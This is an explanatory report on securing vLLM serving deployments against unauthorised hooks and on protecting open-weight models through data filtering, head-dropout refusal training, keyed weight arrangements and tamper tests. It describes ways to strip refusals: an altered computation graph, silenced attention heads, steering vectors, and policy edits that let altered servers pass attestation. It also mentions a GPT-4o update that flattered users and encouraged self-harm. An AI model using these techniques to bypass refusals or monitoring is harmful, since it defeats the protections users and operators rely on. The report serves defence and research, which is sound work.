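Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on vLLM. It has approved one open-weight model and one steering plug-in, IBM's vLLM Hook, which it uses to make answers follow formatting instructions more closely. The plug-in alters the model's computation, so the company can't ban all code that does this. It has to allow the plug-in's alteration and block any others.

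The company packages its software as a container image, a single bundle that holds a program and the libraries it needs. It divides responsibility as follows:

| Part of the deployment | Who signs it | Check at start-up | Who may change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and chat template | Model team | Every file matches the signed list | Model team, with a second reviewer |
| Plug-in configuration and steering vector | Model team | Every file matches the signed list | Model team, with a second reviewer |
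| Image with vLLM, PyTorch and the plug-in | Build system, after code review | The image's hash is on the approved list | Nobody; a change needs a new build |
| Launch settings | Platform team | Settings match on every machine | Platform team, with a second reviewer |
| Steering options in a request | Nobody | None | The company's gateway sets the limits |

When an engineer proposes a change to the source code, a colleague reviews it. A dedicated build system then produces the image. This system is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it can add code that no reviewer sees. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide, recommends reproducible builds as one remedy. Two parties build the image separately from the same source and compare the results, so neither can add anything unnoticed. This works only if every build step produces identical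 bytes. Both builds would still contain any malicious library that the source depends on, so the guide also advises removing unnecessary third-party code. A vLLM server still needs Python, PyTorch and GPU libraries, so the operator has to trust a lot of outside code.

When a server starts, a small loader program checks the signatures and hashes before it launches vLLM. It also has to confirm that the approved plug-in is running because, according to its source code, vLLM logs an error and carries on if a general plug-in fails to load. If the plug-in adds a safeguard, failing to notice that it is missing could be as serious as loading an unapproved one.

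The operator has to approve a server's launch settings as well as its image, because two servers with identical images can compute different things. *Building Clean, Maintainable vLLM Modifications Using the Plugin System* (Bhatt, 2025) describes how one image can serve several models, with an environment variable, a setting passed to the program at launch, selecting the code changes for each.

The company's gateway also needs to remove the steering options from customers' requests. Otherwise, a request can override the plug-in's configuration file, so the signed settings are only defaults.

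### Signing files and the computation graph together

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that puts a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files under one signature. The signing program makes a list, called a manifest, of each file's name and the hash of its contents:

manifest = (name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …

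It then signs the whole manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes a word in the chat template, the template's hash no longer matches the manifest. If they also update the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

One signature over the list protects better than a separate signature for each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine the current weights with an old template that the company had signed and later withdrawn, and every file would pass. Signing the list prevents such mixtures, but a complete old release still has a valid signature, so the loader also needs to check that the release is the one the company currently approves.

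A verifier must also check who signed. IBM tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM identity. The invented company should require its own signature as well as the developer's, because the developer never approved this combination of model, plug-in and settings.

Weights and settings still leave out the computation graph, the set of operations and connections that turns a model's input into its output. Some model formats, such as ONNX, store the graph in a file that people can edit. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, showed that an altered graph can make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, even though its weights have not changed. They recommend three defences:

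- Hash or sign the full graph as well as the weights, so that any change to its operations or their order invalidates the signature.
- Keep a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases.
- Compare the graph with a stored version automatically at each redeployment, and have a person review any difference.

Legitimate optimisation also changes graphs, so the comparison needs a suitable baseline. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of an ONNX optimiser on more than 500 models, in which accuracy changed for nearly 30% of the classification networks. An operator should therefore test and approve the optimised graph that it will run.

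In vLLM, Python code defines the graph, and the engine compiles it for the hardware. The operator can sign the code and record the compiled result for each approved combination of software and GPU. It also has to protect the compiled copies, because vLLM's *Security* documentation warns that the engine loads its caches without cryptographic integrity checks and that files in some cache formats can run arbitrary code when loaded. The operator can fill the cache during the approved build, or start with an empty one, and let only the serving process write to it.

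Like a checksum of the weights, a graph hash cannot reveal a hook that someone attaches in memory after the check.

### Limiting what can reach the serving process

Under the principle of least privilege, people and programs get only the access their jobs require. The serving process needs to read the model and its code, but not change them. Engineers who monitor for faults need logs and performance figures, but not a command line on the server. The build system can publish an image, but doesn't need permission to start one.

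vLLM's documentation supplies most of the concrete settings. The table shows how they would apply to the invented company.

| Way to add or change code | Default in vLLM | Company's setting |
|---|---|---|
| General plug-ins | Every installed one loads | List only the approved names in VLLM_PLUGINS |
| Endpoint plug-ins, which add web routes | None loads | Leave them off the list |
| Worker extension class | None | Fix the approved class in the signed launch settings |
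| Adapters (small sets of extra weights) loaded while the server runs | Off | Keep off |
| Development endpoints | Off | Never set VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE to 1 |
| gRPC, a second network interface | Off | Keep off, or admit only trusted machines |

If VLLM_PLUGINS, which holds the approved list, is unset, vLLM loads all general plug-ins, but if it is set to an empty value, vLLM loads none of them. The list matches names only, not hashes or signatures, so the company relies on the signed image to guarantee that an approved name belongs to the reviewed code. vLLM Hook adds its worker through a separate launch option, the worker extension class, so the company has to control that option too.

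Development mode is especially dangerous because it opens an endpoint that lets callers run arbitrary methods on the engine. Some risky functions are available even when development mode is off. vLLM's API key protects only certain groups of web addresses, which do not include the endpoint that updates the model weights. The documentation therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a server between users and vLLM that passes on requests to approved addresses and blocks the rest.

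A firewall has to cover the connections between machines as well. PyTorch's communication system for distributed work has no authorisation step, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. vLLM can run on Ray, software that spreads work across a cluster. Anyone who can submit work to the cluster can run code on any machine in it, so the operator has to treat access to Ray as permission to install a hook.

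Ray also complicates the check on launch settings. vLLM copies environment variables from the main process to the workers, but never overwrites a value that a worker already has. A check of the main process alone could therefore miss a different setting on one worker.

### Second reviewers and logs

The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed an existing review process. A company can make a second review harder to bypass by configuring its signing service to reject releases without two approvals and its servers to reject releases without a signature. This fails if one administrator can switch off either rule, so changes to the rules also need two approvals.

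A new steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and no reviewer can tell from reading them how the model's answers will change. The second reviewer therefore needs test results for the steered model, including how it responds to harmful requests, because Xiong and colleagues found that even a vector for JSON formatting could weaken refusals.

Logs help only if the people they describe cannot rewrite them. One common design links each entry to the one before it:

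h_n = H(entry_n, h_(n−1))

If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, the correct values of h₄₀ through h₁₀₀ all change. An outside party that has kept the original h₁₀₀ can detect the alteration. If the company keeps the only copy, an insider can recompute the whole chain.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, applies a similar idea to model releases. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, an engineer or automated process receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The system records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which is meant to stop a rogue insider from passing off a new model as an official release. The log exposes such a signature but does not block it, so someone has to watch for unexpected entries.

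The company should log plug-in names, launch settings, approvals and every release of a decryption key, and send the records to a system run by different administrators. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* does this for key releases by sending their logs to a central security-monitoring system, without the content of users' requests.

### Why listing hooks is not enough

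A program can print the hooks registered on every module in a PyTorch model. This takes little compute and is worth doing at start-up and at intervals afterwards. The check would reveal a forward hook that an engineer attached for a test and forgot to remove.

On the invented company's server, however, the list could be empty while the approved plug-in was steering every answer, because the plug-in's default method uses the CUDA graphs instead of forward hooks. Ko and colleagues also wrap functions of the program that runs the model. Bhatt's plug-ins replace methods of vLLM's own classes. vLLM loads general plug-ins in each of its processes before it loads the model, so the replacement methods are in place from the first request.

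| Change to the computation | Appears in the list of hooks? | More suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Forward hook on an attention module | Yes | The list itself |
| Replaced method in a class | No | Compare the function in memory with the signed code |
| Operation recorded in a CUDA graph | No | Compare the recorded operations with an approved recording |
| Different steering vector | No | Hash the vector's file and record any overrides |

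Comparing functions in memory with the signed code covers more cases than listing hooks, but it requires a complete record of what the approved plug-in replaces. Bhatt's patching tool keeps part of such a record by noting each method that a patch replaces, and it raises an error if another patch tries to replace the same one. This helps developers avoid accidents, but the tool does not record replacements made without it.

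Like the monitors discussed earlier, these checks run inside the serving process, so anyone who can install a hook there could also tamper with them. Evidence from the hardware avoids part of this problem.

### What the hardware measures

In confidential computing, a server runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the environment disables debugging features such as breakpoints and can produce signed proof of the code it started with. NVIDIA's Hopper generation extended this protection from CPUs to GPUs (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

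The proof depends on measured start-up. Before a component runs, the system computes its hash and adds it to a protected register. Software cannot simply write a new value there. It can only combine the old value with the next hash:

r_new = H(r_old, H(component))

Suppose a machine loads firmware, then an operating system, then the image that contains vLLM. The final value depends on all three and on their order. One changed byte in the image produces a different value, and no later program can feasibly find an input that restores the approved value.

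A remote verifier can then make access to the model conditional on this evidence. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The server asks an outside key service for the key that decrypts the model.
2. Software in the protected environment collects signed reports from the CPU and GPU and sends them to the service.
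3. An attestation service compares the measurements with approved reference values. It can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA for checking.
4. If the values match, the key service releases the key into protected memory.
5. The server decrypts the model and starts answering requests.

One organisation could run the servers and another the key service. NVIDIA's configuration template lists a separate key-release authority and requires the operator to register the image's hash before that authority releases any production key.

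According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier receives the GPU's driver and firmware versions, along with results that show whether the runtime measurements match the reference values and whether the report contains the number supplied for that check. The number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The reference files give many measurements only generic numbered names, so a customer can confirm that a measurement matches but may not know which component it covers.

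Nothing in this list describes attention. A GPU with an approved driver runs whatever operations the serving software sends, including those of a hook. Evidence about hooks therefore has to come from the CPU side, where Intel's service is a separate verifier for machines with Intel processors. That evidence is useful only if the measurements cover vLLM, its plug-ins and its launch settings.

### How an approved server can still load a hook

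A matching measurement shows what the machine loaded at start-up. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event that adds no delay to later requests. But Python can load more code at any time. If the approved image leaves a debugging interface open or reads plug-ins from an unprotected folder, someone can add a hook later and the original evidence will still be valid. Repeating the attestation would give the same result unless the software adds each newly loaded file to the measurements.

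The image must therefore be unable to load unapproved code. Apple took this approach with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as saying that the servers have no remote command line or interactive debugging, and that code signing stops such tools from loading additional code. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that even the company's reliability staff have no privileged interface that would let them bypass the protections. NVIDIA's template similarly disables remote login and administrator command lines inside the protected machine.

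These restrictions make faults harder to investigate, since an engineer can no longer log in to a failing server to inspect it. They are also harder to apply to vLLM than to software designed for them, because vLLM compiles some of its code when it starts. A strict ban on new code would require the company to do all the compiling during the build.

The company also has to decide what to measure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no model and receives the encrypted weights and architecture afterwards. One approved loader can then serve many models, which is convenient for keeping them secret. But the loader's measurement does not show which architecture it later received. To protect the computation as well as the models' secrecy, the loader must check the signed manifest before running anything.

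Anyone who can edit the approval policy can undo these protections. In an example from the guide, an attacker takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, edits the policy for the decryption key and gains access to the weights. The same kind of edit could add the hash of an altered image to the approved list. Servers running that image would then pass attestation with a hook installed. Changes to the policy therefore need the same two approvals as changes to the code.

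Withholding a decryption key does little to prevent unauthorised hooks when the model's weights are public, as the invented company's are, because someone could download the weights and run an altered server without the key. The company can instead withhold the credential that a server needs to receive customers' requests from the gateway. An altered server could still run, but it would receive no customer requests.

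NVIDIA also lists risks that its design does not address, including flaws in the application itself. If an attacker exploits a flaw in vLLM to run code inside the protected environment, the hardware treats that code as part of the approved workload. Memory encryption could then hinder the operator's own investigators, because it also prevents them from inspecting the server's memory from outside.

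### What the protection costs

NVIDIA tested confidential computing with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on its HGX B300 hardware. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The loss was largest with 128 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is closer to the best of these results than to the worst.

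These are the vendor's own measurements for one model. Both sets of runs used a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from switching to one from an ordinary server. The measured slowdown comes partly from encrypting data between the CPU and GPU and partly from a delay each time the CPU gives the GPU new work. Small pieces of work are slowed most. A steering plug-in that runs Python between GPU operations would probably slow down more than one recorded in a CUDA graph, although NVIDIA did not test either.

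Attestation also takes staff time, because someone has to register new reference values whenever the company updates its image, driver or firmware. Otherwise, the servers will fail attestation and receive no key.

### Which rules reach the serving stack

European and American rules cover changes to a running model only in general terms. Camargo argues that governance has to distinguish auditing a model from auditing the deployed system. Camargo also discusses Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The ban concerns what a system does to people, so it could apply to a manipulative hook as readily as to a manipulative prompt. A hook that only made answers less accurate would normally fall outside the ban.

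The Act's security duties are more relevant to unauthorised hooks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. An intruder's hook would fall within the concerns of both articles. An employee's hook fits Article 15 less clearly, because the article refers to third parties. The invented company probably has neither duty, since it hosts another developer's model and customer service is not normally a high-risk use.

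The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security commitments focus on unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, so they have the same limits against hooks as other security measures centred on model weights.

In 2026, AI companies also agreed with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. These commitments are voluntary, and an audit limited to model tests and the storage of weights would miss a change to the serving software. Audits can go further. Apple's *SOC 3* (2025) report, for example, covers the controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, and its criteria include processing integrity as well as security and confidentiality. An auditor with a similar remit at the invented company could test whether the system blocks a server from starting with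 an unlisted plug-in, or stops one administrator from approving a release alone.

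## What protects a model when its user controls the machine?

Once someone has downloaded a model, they can simply leave out every protection except what the developer built into the weights. Signatures and attestation defend a server against people who don't control it, but users choose the software on their own computers and can attach any hook they like.

A company can configure its loader to check a model's signature and reject altered files, but a user can open the same files with software that skips the check. Even software that performs the check would not detect a hook, because a hook leaves the weight files unchanged. The signature still lets honest users confirm that they have the developer's version.

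Attestation fails for a different reason. It gives a remote party evidence about a machine, and that party can then withhold something the machine needs, such as a decryption key or customers' requests. A developer that has published readable weights has nothing left to withhold. A developer could instead publish encrypted weights and release the key only to approved hardware, which is known as hardware locking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses this approach but doesn't count it as an open-weight release, because users can't run the model independently.

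Casper and colleagues also point out that users can trivially disable safety filters that a developer supplies alongside a model. Users can just as easily disable defences built from hooks, such as AttentionSwitch and Heads of Security.

Protection therefore depends most on what the weights contain. Rescaling attention might weaken a refusal and so expose information the model has learned, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the prompt.

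### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They measured the effect with expert-written questions that serve as a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list that another language model had compiled. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all the documents flagged by the word search, or 8% to 9% of the total.

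The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing topics. This was more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, could withstand. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal vectors when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

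O'Brien and colleagues also tested edits to internal vectors. These worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test, but not when the model rated each answer separately. They suspect that the edits helped the model exploit the test format rather than recover missing facts. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant. None of the edits rescaled attention, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about attention hooks.

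Filtering does not help when the information is in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. When each question came with its abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence held when the user both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model. Attention steering also works on text in the prompt, so a user could direct a filtered model to the relevant passage. This may add little danger, because someone who can find the passage can also read it.

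The resistance to fine-tuning also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not many, and someone able to run a short fine-tuning job could probably run a longer one. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

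Developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they took one training step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

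| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage grew with model size, although two million tokens is still very little. The figure is not comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because that paper used larger models and measured answers to questions. Suppression also somewhat weakened the models in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. They tested resistance to fine-tuning but did not test resistance to hooks.

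### Spreading refusals across attention heads

Much of the knowledge that has harmful uses is also useful, so developers can't filter it all out and instead train models to refuse some requests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that silencing a small minority of attention heads made four open models much more likely to answer harmful requests (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, 2025).

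Their remedy was to fine-tune each model while a hook silenced heads at random. If o_h is a head's output and β is the probability of silencing it, the hook replaces the output with

o′_h = z_h × o_h / (1 − β)

Here z_h is 0 with probability β and 1 otherwise. The researchers set β to 0.5, which zeroed the output of about half the heads each time and doubled the output of the others. Each head's average contribution stayed the same, but refusals could not depend on any particular head.

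The training data included 256 harmful instructions and the model's own responses to them. It also included harmless instructions, used with every head active to preserve normal answers. The finished model doesn't need the hook, because training has changed its weights.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under four kinds of jailbreak, from the least to the most successful.

| Model | Before training | After training |
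|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 81–100% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% |

When the researchers silenced heads again after training, harmful answers increased much more gradually. MMLU scores fell by about one point in three models and did not fall in the fourth. Refusals of harmless requests rose by two points in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the others. The main comparison is with the original models, which had no extra safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from silencing heads at random.

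Silencing a head is different from rescaling its attention. In the earlier worked example, a head's output was (1, 9). Silencing it gives (0, 0). If renormalised rescaling changes the first token's share to p′, the output is

p′ × (10, 0) + (1 − p′) × (0, 10) = (10p′, 10 − 10p′)

The two entries always sum to 10, so changing p′ can change which text the head draws on but can't stop it from contributing. Huang and colleagues therefore don't show how refusals respond to attention rescaling.

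Spreading refusals across more attention heads should still make a model less sensitive to edits confined to a few of them, but it should help less against methods that change every head, such as InstABoost. The consistency-training experiments described earlier also suggest that changes in attention affect behaviour through the residual stream, which a user can edit directly.

### Locking abilities behind a key

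El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, propose publishing one set of weights that works in two arrangements. Anyone can use the public arrangement, but the private one requires a key. They build such a model in four steps:

1. The developer sets aside about 5% of the parameters and creates a random key. The key lists pairs of attention heads, and pairs of units in the feed-forward blocks, that will swap places between layers.
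2. During pretraining, the model learns to work in both arrangements. The swappable parameters learn only from the private arrangement, so the public one comes to rely on the rest.
3. The developer fine-tunes only the swappable parameters on private data, in the private arrangement. A penalty discourages changes to the public model's answers.
4. The developer publishes the weights and gives the key to authorised users.

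The key contains positions, not parameter values. A program can apply it after loading the published file, so the file's checksum is the same for both arrangements.

If there are N positions and the key contains k swaps, the number of possible keys is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!)

There are 630 ways to make two swaps among 10 positions. The key for the larger of the two models, with 650 million parameters, takes about 104,000 bits to specify, so nobody could find it by trying every possibility.

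In the experiments, the 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish only in its private arrangement. In a separate test of instruction following, another model rated the private arrangement's answers better than reference answers over 85% of the time, and the public arrangement's about 15% of the time. A smaller model, with 180 million parameters, recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. The public arrangement needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model. Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubled the computation, but training the private one every twentieth step added only about 5%.

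The model recalled almost none of the biographies until more than 90% of the key was correct. Fine-tuning the public model on half of the biographies did not reveal the other half. However, the private training left statistical traces that partly showed which parameters the key moves. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security, and they list analysis of the model's internal activity among the attacks they did not test.

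Anyone who obtains the complete key can unlock the private abilities in any downloaded copy. The key for the 650-million-parameter model would fit in about 13 kilobytes, so it would be easier to copy unnoticed than the weights, whose large size RAND saw as an advantage in protecting them. The developer can't cancel a leaked key or easily replace it, because the model learned the key's arrangement during pretraining. A new model with a new key would not affect existing copies.

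Separate keys for several levels of access could limit the damage from a leak, since a key for a lower level would not unlock a higher one. Authorised users would still run the private model on their own machines, with any hooks they chose. El Feghali and colleagues leave key management to future work.

### Hosted access or open release?

A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit requests, update safeguards and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these controls over a copy once someone has downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published that model's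 weights.

Releasing a model's weights has benefits that hosting the model can't easily match. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists private use, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. Much of this research requires hooks. Outside researchers could test PASTA, SpotLight and the other attention methods because they had the weights and were able to change the computation. Huang and colleagues used a hook to train safer models. A rule or technical lock that stopped users from attaching hooks would also stop this work.

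Publishing weights makes users harder to supervise, but it also lets customers check the companies that host a model, using methods such as TOPLOC and DiFR that require the approved weights. A developer could instead host a closed model and give selected researchers tools for reading and editing its internal values, but the developer would decide who received the tools and what they could do with them.

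The two sides disagree more about the most capable models than about ordinary ones. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has never advocated a ban. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in the debate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes basing how openly each model is released on its demonstrated safety. A developer could also publish one version of a model and host another. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar split for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users.

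Keeping one model closed may only delay the spread of its abilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin argues that the United States should therefore develop safer open models itself. A delay of several months could still give defenders time to prepare.

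### Why release tests should include hooks

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to test what users could do with them before release. Those tests need to cover more than the model as supplied and fine-tuned versions of it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple methods requiring no fine-tuning could overcome safeguards built to resist fine-tuning. They edited the weights rather than using a live hook, but a hook can have the same effect as many weight edits.

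Some defences define an attack in a way that excludes hooks. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a model resist learning forbidden material after release, and defines an attack as a procedure that turns the released parameters into new ones. A hook leaves the parameters unchanged, so a model could meet this standard without anyone testing it with a hook.

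Casper and colleagues argue that a full assessment should cover steering, model editing and pruning (removing parts of the network) as well as fine-tuning. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a more standard approach and compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

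Before releasing a model, developers could test it against hooks by asking it the same questions with no hook, with a hook that changes nothing, and with attention steering, head scaling and activation steering at several strengths. They should include harmless uses of hooks, since Xiong and colleagues showed that these can weaken refusals too. The tests need no extra training, so each should take less compute than a fine-tuning test. They can't rule out a stronger edit that nobody tried, and O'Brien and colleagues note the same limit in their own experiments.

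The test should measure refusals and knowledge separately. If a model stops refusing but still can't answer the dangerous questions, filtering may have worked. If it answers them correctly, the developer should assume the model has no refusals when deciding whether to publish the weights.
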